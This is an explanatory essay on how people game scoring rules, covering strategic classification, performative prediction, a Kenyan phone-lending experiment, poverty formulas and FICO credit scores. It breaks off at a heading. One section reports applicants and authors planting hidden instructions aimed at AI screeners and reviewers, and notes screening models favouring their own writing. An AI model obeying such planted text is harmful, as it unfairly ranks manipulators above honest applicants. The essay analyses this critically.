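Lenders and employers usually build a scoring rule from past data, much of it about people who had no reason to influence the features the rule uses. Once the rule decides who gets a loan or a job, applicants have a reason to change those features, which then tend to become less reliable predictors, an example of Goodhart's law. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this does harm, what a deployer can do about it, and how those remedies burden honest applicants.

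### Ana and Ben

Suppose an employer scores candidates on a single feature. Each candidate has a natural level of it, *x*, which is what she would show if nothing depended on it. The rule pays her *b* for every unit she shows, in money or in a better chance of the job. Shifting the feature by an amount *s* costs her (*c*/2)*s*², so each extra unit costs more than the last, and a higher *c* means that she finds shifting harder. Her gain from shifting is:

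*bs* − (*c*/2)*s*²

Shifting a little more raises her payoff by *b* per unit and lowers it by *cs* per unit, so she stops when the two are equal, at *s* = *b*/*c*, and shows *x* + *b*/*c*.

Ana has a natural level of 5 and a cost of 1. Ben has a natural level of 6 and a cost of 4. The employer cares about the natural level, so Ben is the better candidate.

| | Natural level | Shown when *b* = 1 | Shown when *b* = 2 |
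|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (*c* = 1) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben (*c* = 4) | 6 | 6.25 | 6.5 |

Ana ranks first when the rule awards 2 points per unit, but Ben ranks first when it awards 1. The order changes at *b* = 4/3 points per unit, where both show about 6.33.

If Ben's cost were also 1, Ana would show 7 and Ben 8 at the higher rate, so Ben would still come first. Equal shifts don't harm a ranking, and an employer with a fixed pass mark can raise it by the size of the shift. The harm comes from unequal costs. Ana's may be lower because she has more free time than Ben, understands the system better or can pay for coaching, none of which the employer wants to reward.

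Putting less weight on an easily gamed feature can therefore make a score more accurate, but how far an organization can reduce that weight, *b*, depends on how it uses the score. An employer that only wants to rank people could make *b* tiny. A lender that uses the score to set the size of each loan needs *b* to be large enough that it lends noticeably more to reliable borrowers than to unreliable ones.

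The model also treats every shift as gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) instead lets the same action raise both the feature and the quality it is meant to measure. If Ana's two extra units came from learning the job, she might deserve to rank first.

### Choosing a rule in anticipation

A deployer that knows people will respond to a rule can account for this before publishing it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury, which classifies people, and a Contestant, who wants the Jury to accept him. The Jury publishes its classifier first. The Contestant sees it and may change his features at a cost. The Jury succeeds if its decision is correct for his original features.

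One example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which is strongly related to success at school. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books. The school would do better to predict how parents will respond to each possible rule, then choose the rule that works best after they have responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and it depends on the first player, here the school, committing to its choice.

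Many real decisions are all or nothing, unlike the payment per unit that Ana and Ben faced. Suppose that acceptance for a loan is worth 2 to every applicant, that everyone has Ana's cost of 1, and that the lender wants to accept people whose natural level is above 6. Spending 2 buys a shift of 2, so no applicant will shift by more than that. If the lender sets the cutoff at 6, everyone above 4 can get in. If it sets the cutoff at 8, only people above 6 find it worthwhile to qualify, so the lender accepts exactly the people it wants.

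That solution fails when applicants have different costs. An applicant with Ben's cost of 4 can shift by only 1 before the effort outweighs the value of the loan. If his natural level is 6.5, he deserves a loan, but he can't profitably reach 8.

Finding the best rule can also be computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for separable costs, where the cost of a change is the price of the new position minus the value of the old one, as with buying books. For costs in general, they proved that no efficient method can reliably come close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. They also tested their method on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using simulated gaming. It classified more accurately than a standard method even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had got the costs partly wrong.

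### Deriving a strategy-robust rule

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, turned this idea into a way of estimating a rule from data. Let *y* be the right decision for a person, such as the right size of loan, and let the rule be *a* + *bx*. Ordinary regression chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the average of:

(*y* − *a* − *bx*)²

This assumes that people will go on showing *x*. The strategy-robust estimator puts in what they will show once the rule is in force:

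(*y* − *a* − *b*(*x* + *b*/*c*))²

It therefore minimises error on anticipated behaviour instead of observed behaviour. The weight *b* now appears twice, because it determines both how the lender uses the feature and how far people shift it. Write *e* for the error that remains for each person, the part inside the outer brackets. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives:

average of *e*(*x* + *b*/*c*) = −average of *e*(*b*/*c*)

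A lender that ran a regression on the gamed data would set the left side to zero. The right side accounts for the further shifting that a higher weight would cause.

If everyone has the same cost, *b*/*c* is the same for everyone. The errors average zero, so the right side is zero, and the best weight is the one ordinary regression would choose from ungamed data. Only *a* changes, to subtract the common shift. The case in which Ana and Ben have equal costs is an example of this.

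The estimator usually reduces the weight on a feature if some people can shift it more easily than others for reasons unrelated to quality, but tends to increase the weight if deserving people find it easier to shift, because a large shift is then a sign of quality.

Björkegren and colleagues illustrated the difference with 10,000 simulated people and three features. The first feature predicted the right decision best but was the easiest to game. Gaming was ten times as hard for a random half of the people as for the other half.

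| Rule | Weight on the first feature | Squared error on training data | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 3.54 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Retrained 1,001 times | 0.30 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Each retrained rule fitted the latest data well but failed as soon as people responded to it. The strategy-robust rule looked worst on the training data, so a deployer that compared rules only on past data would have rejected it.

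The simulated people behaved exactly as the estimator assumed, and the estimator was given the distribution of how hard it was for them to game the rule. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show a case where gaming matters a great deal. A real deployer has to measure how hard gaming is, as Björkegren and colleagues did in a field experiment in Kenya.

### Data that depend on the model

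A prediction can change people's behaviour even if nobody tries to game it. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict, with strategic classification as a special case. In this theory, the data depend on which model is in use.

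Suppose a lender charges more when it expects more defaults, and the higher charges cause more borrowers to default, so that the default rate is 10% plus half the rate the lender predicts. The lender starts by predicting 0%, and 10% default. It retrains on that result and predicts 10%, and 15% default. It then predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. Each round halves the gap between the prediction and 20%. The lender can stop at 20%, because that prediction produces a default rate of 20%.

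Now suppose each predicted point adds 1.2 points to the default rate instead of 0.5. The lender predicts 0%, then 10%, 22%, 36.4% and 53.7%. Each change is 1.2 times the one before, and after three more rounds the formula gives a default rate above 100%. Each retraining makes the lender's prediction worse, although the new prediction fits the latest data perfectly.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single model if:

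*εβ*/*γ* < 1

The sensitivity, *ε*, measures how far the data move when the model changes. The other two symbols depend on how the deployer measures error. *β* is how strongly a change in the data affects the model, and *γ* is how sharply error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. In the default example, with squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is that the response is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any of their assumptions does not hold.

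A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it would produce. In the default example, the stable and optimal models are the same if the prediction changes only the average outcome and not how widely outcomes vary.

A stable prediction does not always have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, predicting a 75% chance of heads makes the chance exactly 75%, so the prediction is stable, and its average squared error is 0.1875. Predicting 83% raises the chance only to 77%, so the prediction is wrong, but the average squared error falls to 0.1833 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

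A bank could reduce its prediction errors by charging a doubtful borrower so much that she was almost certain to default. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), calls this steering and distinguishes it from learning. A model that is optimal in the sense of having the smallest error may still be bad for the people it describes, and even for the deployer.

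A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because its data never contradict it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error of all. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions affect people only weakly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however people react to them, but that these predictions are often undesirable.

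### When retraining does not settle

In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why by plotting the outcome against the forecast, both from 0 to 1. An unbroken line across the square must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

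When a decision depends on a cutoff, outcomes can jump at that cutoff, leaving no prediction that comes true. This happens if a lender gives debt counselling to anyone whose predicted chance of default is at least one half, the counselling always works, and everyone without it defaults. A high prediction leads to no defaults, so the lender retrains the model and it predicts 0. Everyone then defaults, so the lender retrains it again and it predicts 1. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for as long as the lender keeps retraining.

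Even where a stable model exists, it may be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that the problem abruptly becomes harder when *εβ*/*γ* passes 1. Just above that value, finding a stable model is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game of strategy, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even with squared error and a linear response.

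The result concerns the worst case with many interacting features. In the one-number example with a response of 1.2, it is easy to solve *p* = 10 + 1.2*p* and get a stable prediction of −50, which is impossible as a default rate. But a deployer with hundreds of features can't count on better software to stabilize a retraining process that keeps swinging.

One solution is to choose at random among several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) showed that such mixtures can be stable however people respond, even when their responses change abruptly at a cutoff. The lender in the counselling example could predict a default probability of one half for a random half of its borrowers and slightly less for the rest. Half of all borrowers would then default, and no single prediction would fit the combined data noticeably better.

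*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number of models a deployer must try on real people before finding a stable mixture of models. That number grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the model, but each tenfold gain in precision adds a fixed number of trials instead of multiplying them. The reduction matters in practice because a large platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. But a stable mixture can still have high error, and a lender using one might give two identical applicants different scores because it drew different models for them.

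Lenders have a further problem, because they learn whether someone repays only if they lend to her. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) showed that retraining only on accepted people can mislead the deployer and remove the guarantee that retraining will settle on a stable rule. A lender that wrongly rejects a group of reliable applicants never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

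When people respond strongly to a scoring rule, the deployer also has a harder time knowing how uncertain the rule's predictions are. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) found that the strength of people's response determines both whether retraining settles and whether the deployer can attach valid margins of error to the predictions.

### Muddled information

A score of 7 like Ana's could also come from someone with a natural level of 7 who never games. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) use "natural action" for what a person would do without any incentive, and "gaming ability" for how easily she can raise that action. They found that as the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

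*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), by the same two economists, calculates what a deployer should do about this. Its formula for behaviour matches the one for Ana and Ben, with gaming ability in place of 1/*c*. In its main example, natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. The table gives the weight under different policies and the average squared error that follows from the formula, assuming the deployer sets the rest of the rule as well as it can.

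| Policy | Weight on the feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the weight from ungamed data | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrain until stable | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A deployer that ignores gaming does no better here than one that gives everyone the same decision. Retraining until the rule is stable removes most of the error, and committing to a lower weight removes a little more.

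The lower weight helps because it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the data better. The stable rule already makes the best possible use of its data, so after a small move away from it, the deployer still uses the data almost as well.

Keeping the weight at 0.59 takes self-discipline, because after people respond to it, a fresh regression would give 0.74. A deployer that followed the regression would invite more gaming and end up back at 0.68. Competition makes restraint harder, because a single bank that gives credit data less weight than the data seem to justify loses business to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik suggest that in such a market a government might have to intervene to get the more accurate result.

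Their conclusion can reverse if the deployer values the ability to game the rule. *Stakes and Signals*, a study of a Brazilian exam, may be an example. Similar students took the same test either as an assessment of their school or to compete for places at top universities. The gap between rich and poor students' scores widened when university places were at stake, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for the test. But the scores also predicted university performance better, possibly because preparing for an exam draws on habits or resources that also help at university.

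### Who pays for accuracy

Raising the cutoff from 6 to 8 made the lender's decisions more accurate but left its applicants worse off. A reliable applicant with a natural level of 6.5 would have passed the old cutoff without doing anything. She must now shift by 1.5, which costs her 1.125, to get the loan she already deserved.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average effort or money that qualified people must spend to be accepted. They assume that looking more qualified takes effort or money and looking less qualified takes neither. Under that assumption, any rule that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also has a higher social burden. The most accurate rule has the highest burden of any rule worth considering, and Milli and colleagues argue that a deployer should often choose a cutoff between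 those of these two rules.

The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged people. An applicant with a natural level of 6.5 and Ben's cost of 4 would have to pay 4.5 to reach the new cutoff, more than the loan is worth to him. Milli and colleagues showed that making a rule more robust can widen such gaps between groups. An auditor who looked only at the lender's overall accuracy would miss this.

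The trade-off is specific to raising a cutoff. When the rule for Ana and Ben paid 1 per unit instead of 2, Ana's spending fell from 2 to 0.5, Ben's fell from 0.5 to 0.125, and the ranking also improved. A deployer that can make graded decisions, such as varying the size of a loan, may therefore be able to reduce both gaming and the burden on honest people.

Lenders may drift towards strict cutoffs without anyone planning it. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, modelled lenders and applicants who gradually adopt whatever has worked best for others. Lenders could set a low, medium or high bar. Good applicants could pay to improve further or stay as they were. Bad applicants could pay to improve or pay less to fake their data. In the basic version, lenders tended to become strict, so good applicants had to pay to be accepted. Faster retraining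 did not always help and could lead to widespread gaming by unqualified applicants.

### When people are not fully informed or rational

Most of these models assume that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that this assumption is a poor basis for studying decisions with a cutoff. If everyone behaved this way, people just below the cutoff would all move up to it, leaving a gap in the scores below the cutoff and a cluster of people exactly at it.

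American credit scores from 2003 show no such jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders also used other information and other cutoffs, which would blur any jump. Jumps did appear in New York school exams, where teachers raised students' marks to just above the pass mark while grading. They disappeared after reforms largely stopped teachers from doing this. The teachers knew the cutoff and controlled the marks directly, whereas students and most loan applicants have much less control over their scores.

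The assumption also makes the theory fragile. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the stable models the theory predicts can cease to exist if even a small random share of people don't respond to the rule. A deployer that expects everyone to game the rule as far as it benefits them will also set an unnecessarily high cutoff. In the earlier example, an honest, qualified applicant at 7 who doesn't know she needs to reach 8 will be refused.

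People who know only that an AI is judging them, like Goergen and colleagues' participants, are even further from the standard model. In that model, such a person shifts by her guess at *b* divided by *c*. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who respond to their own estimate of a hidden rule, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) models people more realistically instead of assuming they are perfectly rational.

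Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a small change to the standard model, so that each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some people then overshoot the cutoff and others fall short, so the jump disappears. Stable models exist again, and the best cutoff is less strict and burdens qualified people less. To use this approach, a deployer would have to measure how well people understand its rule as well as how hard it is for them to game it.

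## How much do people game a rule they can see?

People who can see a scoring rule change their behaviour to suit it, but usually less skilfully than the standard theory assumes. In a field experiment in Kenya, showing people the rule raised its errors by 23% when the rule was an ordinary one, but by only 9.3% when it was designed with gaming in mind. Colombian officials who learned a poverty formula seem to have gamed it far more precisely, because they could influence the scores directly.

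### What it costs to change a phone habit

Digital lenders in Kenya judge applicants partly by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan when Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran their experiment in 2019 and 2020. They describe a fraudster who spent months testing one lender's system with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Their own results are in a manuscript dated October 2025, and the *American Economic Review* published the article in its ninth issue of 2026, according to EconPapers.

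The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as when they called or texted and which apps they opened. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to predictions about them, such as whether they had a high income. The average weekly payment was about the size of a typical digital loan, but participants could keep it.

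Before testing any predictions, the researchers measured how hard it was for people to change each behaviour. In some weeks the app paid people the same whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks it paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random.

In the model used for Ana and Ben, someone who earns *b* for each unit of a feature shifts that feature by *b*/*c*. The estimated cost *c* therefore determines how far the model predicts a typical participant would shift a feature for a reward of one cent per action.

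| Behaviour | Estimated cost, *c* | Weekly change for one cent per action (1/*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 more texts |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 more calls |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 more calls |
| Receiving texts from different people | 6.04 | 0.2 more people |

Texts are cheap and people can send them on their own, but receiving a call depends on someone else. Complicated features, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were even harder to change. Rewarding one behaviour could also change another. When the app paid people for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, perhaps to ask contacts to ring them.

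Taken together, the rewards clearly changed the behaviours they targeted, but the estimates for single behaviours are imprecise. In a direct comparison, a reward of one cent per text increased the number of texts by an estimated 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1.

People also differed in how easily they could game the rule. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to shift behaviour as someone at the 10th. Differences like this distort a ranking, and a lender would struggle to predict them. The best predictor the researchers found was whether people described themselves as good with technology, and those who did found gaming only 9% easier than the rest.

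A lender might prefer to ask people how hard each behaviour is to change rather than measure it. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online survey workers. Their guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations of the income prediction, a rule built on the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement available from the measurements. For predicting intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement.

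### Hidden and visible rules in Kenya

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as a particular type of person, such as a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a standard rule, which assumed people would behave as usual, or a strategy-robust rule, which used the measured costs to anticipate how people would change their behavior.

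The researchers also randomised whether participants saw the rule. Some learned only the goal and the reward, while others also saw the formula in plain words, along with sliders that calculated what they would earn. This explanation was fuller than most lenders give. People in focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the app would offer 5 shillings for every 10 calls instead of half a shilling for each.

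The standard income rule added 0.63 cents for each call a person made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The strategy-robust rule added almost as much for each call, 0.54 cents, but subtracted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It also subtracted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a number people found harder to change, and gave no weight to texts received at other times.

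Participants who knew only the goal mostly guessed wrong. Across all the targets, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the hidden rule. Of all the estimated changes, 21% were statistically significant in the wrong direction and 14% in the rewarded direction. People trying to look like high earners made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, but neither change was significant.

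When participants could see the rule, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction. Of all the estimates, 17% were significant in that direction and only 3.5% were significant in the wrong one. People therefore needed to see the rule to game it with any success, as one would expect if they otherwise rely on lay beliefs.

The table shows the typical error in dollars, meaning the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known their true characteristics. It combines all the targets, with standard errors in brackets.

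| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 (0.02) | 3.74 (0.02) |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| Reward offered, rule shown | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Showing them the strategy-robust rule instead would result in an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). Switching rules therefore removed 59% of the increase from showing the standard rule, although the standard error of 18.7 points leaves that share uncertain. The strategy-robust rule did about 11% worse when people could see it than when it was hidden.

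When both rules were visible, the strategy-robust rule's error was 51 cents lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). For income predictions alone, its error was 19 cents lower, but with only 74 to 90 weekly observations for each rule, that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495). The experiment supports the method across a range of predictions but doesn't establish that it works for each one.

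### How far the Kenya result carries

Participants gamed the standard rule much less than the researchers' model predicted. Based on the measured costs, the model predicted that the standard rule's error would rise from $3.66 to $7.78 once people could see it. The error actually rose from $3.78 with the rule hidden to $4.64 with it shown, about a fifth of the predicted increase. The model was much more accurate for the strategy-robust rule, predicting an error of $4.02 when the actual error was $4.13.

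The response may have been modest partly because the rules paid little for each action. Under the standard income rule, ten extra calls earned about 6 cents. A borrower just below the cutoff for a loan has much more to gain from a small change, so she might try harder.

The phone data were also weak predictors to begin with. They explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, an R-squared of about 0.03, which the researchers attribute to a small, fairly similar group of people observed for a short time. With an R-squared of 0.03, the typical error is:

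√(1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.985

times what it would be if the app paid everyone the same average amount. On these two targets, the rules were only about 1.5% better than ignoring phone use altogether, so they had little accuracy to lose. A lender with better data has more to lose. It would probably also give its features more weight, and borrowers would then have more reason to game them.

The 23% is an average across very different targets. For income, showing people the standard rule raised its error by less than 4%. Two of the other targets were counts of texts people had sent or received earlier, and a rule that predicts texting from texting is probably easy to game. A lender can't assume that showing people its rule would raise the rule's error by 23%, or by as little as it did for income.

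The changes participants made to their behaviour could not make them richer or more intelligent, so any success was gaming rather than improvement. A lender's rule might also reward paying bills on time, in which case some of applicants' changes in behaviour would make them better borrowers.

### Officials who learned a poverty formula

In the early 1990s, Colombia's government decided to direct social spending towards the poor, using a census that recorded facts such as the condition of people's homes. A formula turned the answers into a poverty score, and households below a cutoff could qualify for programmes such as health insurance. The people who learned this formula could influence other people's scores, whereas the Kenyan participants could only change their own behaviour.

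*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) documents that some local politicians at first timed the census interviews around elections. When the government later released the scoring formula to local officials, a sharp break appeared in the scores, exactly at the cutoff. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive and politicians had more reason to seek votes. An earlier version of the paper also reports that some households had their scores lowered.

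The formula's release wasn't randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the pattern. But there is no natural reason for poverty to jump at an administrative cutoff, and Camacho and Conover describe the pattern as corruption.

The Colombian officials gamed a simple published formula rather than an AI, but a lender that hid its rule from applicants could face the same problem if it shared the rule with sales staff. An employee paid for each approved loan might know which answers to change on an application, even if the applicant didn't.

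Households can also game a poverty score themselves, by giving false answers or by changing what they own. Banerjee, Hanna, Olken and Sumarto (2018 working paper) tested both in a nationwide experiment in Indonesia. In some provinces, the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to the census it used to target aid. Households there reported fewer televisions for a time, but television sales did not fall.

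These households had not seen a formula, though they could guess that owning a television would count against them. Hiding a television from an interviewer is much easier than going without one. In Kenya, the app recorded what people did, so they couldn't simply claim to have made more calls. A deployer that relies on applicants' unchecked statements may therefore see more gaming than the Kenya experiment suggests.

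### Effort in the wrong places

Even people who can see a rule and want to satisfy it may respond badly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a relative applying to college. An AI system would predict whether the college would admit the relative, and a bar chart showed how much weight the system gave each part of the application.

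Participants had ten hours of preparation to divide among the parts of an application. The first four hours on any part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and further hours by 1 point each. The researchers randomly varied whether the application had two or four parts and whether the parts had similar or unequal weights.

| Version | Best use of the ten hours | Participants who found it |
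|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | At most 6 hours on either part | 21 of 27 |
| Four parts, similar weights | At most 4 hours on any part | 14 of 25 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 8 hours on the résumé, 2 on the cover letter | 5 of 24 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 8 hours on the interview, 2 on the résumé and cover letter | 1 of 24 |

The third version shows why the task was hard. The fifth hour on the résumé adds only half as many points as the first hour on the cover letter. But the résumé's weight is more than twice as large, so the résumé hour still adds more to the overall score. A ninth hour on the résumé adds just 1 point, and by then the cover letter is the better choice.

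In that version, participants spent an average of 2.1 hours too few on the résumé. When there were four unequal parts, they spent 4.1 hours too few on the interview, the most important part. They also spent an average of 1.8 hours on a LinkedIn profile, which was the least important part and should have received none. Eighteen of the 24 participants spent some time on it. A few participants made the opposite mistake and put all ten hours into the most important part.

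Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of this to people misperceiving the weights, underestimating how much important features count and overestimating how much minor ones do. But someone could read the chart correctly and still fail to work out how the hours, points and weights combine. They might also dislike neglecting any part of an application. Even when the weights were similar, some participants spent too long on the résumé, apparently because it started with the lower score.

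The participants advised an imaginary relative, and the researchers paid them by the hour. Real applicants would have more reason to think carefully, and a calculator like the one in the Kenyan app would do the arithmetic for them. The study shows that a chart of weights may not be enough for people to respond well, but groups of about 25 are too small to show how common each kind of mistake would be among real applicants.

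### Why mistakes can help or hurt the deployer

Whether a deployer benefits when people game its rule badly depends on how many of them it would have been right to reject. Suppose ten loan applicants just below the cutoff could reach it by directing their effort well, but all ten misjudge the weights and fall short. If seven of them would have defaulted, the lender avoids seven bad loans and misses three good ones. If seven would have repaid, it misses seven good loans and avoids only three bad ones.

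Ebrahimi and colleagues proved a general version of this result and illustrated it with simulated applicants. In their model, people can also do nothing because they wrongly think they have already passed, give up because they wrongly think the cutoff is out of reach, or do more than they need to. The effect on the deployer depends on whether qualified or unqualified people make most of these mistakes. In one simulation, the deployer adjusted its rule to account for the mistakes but still did worse than it would have with perfectly rational applicants, while the qualified applicants were better off.

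These results about deployers come from the model, because the college study included no real admissions decisions. The results in *Beyond Rational Illusion* also come from a model, in which a classifier accounts for psychological biases when it predicts how people will respond. The paper separately counts the good applicants a classifier rejects because it is too defensive and the bad ones it accepts because it is not defensive enough. Its tests use credit and other datasets with simulated responses.

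Applicants may also stop making these mistakes if they ask a chatbot for help, which would bring their behaviour closer to what the standard theory assumes. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) starts from the premise that people increasingly consult language models before they respond to a decision rule. A current chatbot can easily work out how to divide ten hours between four parts of an application. The Kenya experiment took place before chatbots were common, so it may understate how well people could game the same rules now.

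### Writing for a language model

Employers increasingly use language models to read job applications, and some academic referees use them to help judge papers. These models respond to wording, which a writer can change far more easily than her work history or results.

Using AI to write an application is not necessarily gaming. A nurse who is good at her job but writes poorly may use a chatbot to describe her experience more clearly, which gives the employer a more accurate picture of her. But an applicant can also use one to sound more capable than she is. Employers could learn something about an applicant from good writing when it took time and skill, but they learn less from it once anyone can produce it in a minute.

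Some screening models prefer their own writing. If an employer names its model, applicants can game the screening by using the matching chatbot, which is likely to write the highest-scoring résumé. Those who can't or won't switch to that chatbot may then rank below less qualified people who do.

Some people go further and plant instructions to the model in a document, where a human reader is unlikely to notice them. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding such instructions, aimed at AI reviewers, in 17 research preprints. That month the machine-learning conference ICML declared that planting them to get a favourable review was scientific misconduct. Recruiters have also found hidden text in job applications. These cases don't show how common the practice is, because they include only people who were caught.

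Planted text doesn't fit well into Ana and Ben's theory, in which each further shift is harder than the last. Someone in Kenya who wanted a higher score had to keep making calls, but a person who plants an instruction does so only once, and if it works it may raise her score by any amount. Reducing the weight on one feature wouldn't solve this, because the text interferes with the judge rather than with a feature it measures. The main downside for the writer is the risk that somebody will find the text.

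*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* examines that risk in an economic model of peer review. Referees can read a paper themselves or hand it to an AI, which takes less effort. If the AI judges papers poorly and every referee relies on it, reviews stop distinguishing good papers from bad ones and peer review collapses.

The possibility of planted text can prevent this if referees have a moderate chance of detecting it. Only researchers with weak papers then risk planting text, so a referee who finds it learns that the paper is probably weak. The danger of being fooled also gives referees a reason to read some papers themselves. This result holds only where AI reviews are poor, so it becomes less relevant as the models improve.

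It may also be less relevant to hiring. The benefit depends on good authors staying honest, which they have reason to do if they expect a fair review. A well-qualified job applicant who has received dozens of automated refusals may not expect a fair review, so she may plant text too. An employer that rejected everyone it caught would then lose some of its best candidates.

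## What do credit scores show about living under a known score?

Consumer credit is the longest-running case of people knowing that a formula is scoring them. Fair Isaac, now called FICO, introduced its score in the United States in 1989, and 90% of the top US lenders use it today. Some borrowers have responded by paying their bills more reliably, and others have rented a stranger's credit history. In March 2026 the German credit agency SCHUFA went further by introducing a score that people can calculate themselves.

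### What FICO publishes and what it keeps back

In its FAQ, FICO (2026) lists five kinds of information that affect its score and gives the approximate weight of each. The score generally runs from 300 to 850.

| Category | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Late payments, debts in collection, bankruptcy |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances, and the share of available credit in use |
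| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the oldest and newest accounts, and the average |
| New credit | 10% | Recent applications and new accounts |
| Credit mix | 10% | Cards, instalment loans, mortgages and so on |

FICO also lists what it leaves out, including income, savings, age and address. From this partial rule disclosure, a borrower learns which way most of her choices will move her score, but not how far, because FICO keeps the formula secret. She can't work it out from the weights, since the importance of each item depends on the rest of her credit report. FICO says that using less of her available credit generally helps, but it names no ideal percentage. She also may not know which version of the score her lender uses.

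### Improvement, gaming and things in between

Lenders use credit scores to predict whether people will pay their debts, so someone who sets up automatic payments to pay on time and protect her score actually becomes a better borrower.

Someone who lowers a card balance may be improving their finances or gaming their score. FICO's research shows that people who use a large share of their credit limits are more likely to have trouble paying. A woman who spends less and cuts a long-standing card debt from $2,000 to $500 has reduced that risk. Another woman charges $2,000 a month to a card with a $5,000 limit and always pays in full. If her bank reports the balance just before she pays, she appears to be using 40% of her limit. If she pays $1,500 a few days earlier, she appears to be using 10%, although her finances are the same. This is gaming, but it probably does lenders little harm, because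 someone who is short of money can't pay early.

Disputing an entry in a credit report can be error correction or gaming. US law requires credit bureaus, and the companies that supply their data, to correct inaccurate information. But a borrower who disputes a real debt and gets it deleted has gamed the score. FICO doesn't check whether the information in a report is accurate, so it can't distinguish the two. Paying off a debt in collection doesn't remove it from the report, where it stays for seven years, so people may be tempted to dispute accurate debts.

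### Renting a stranger's credit history

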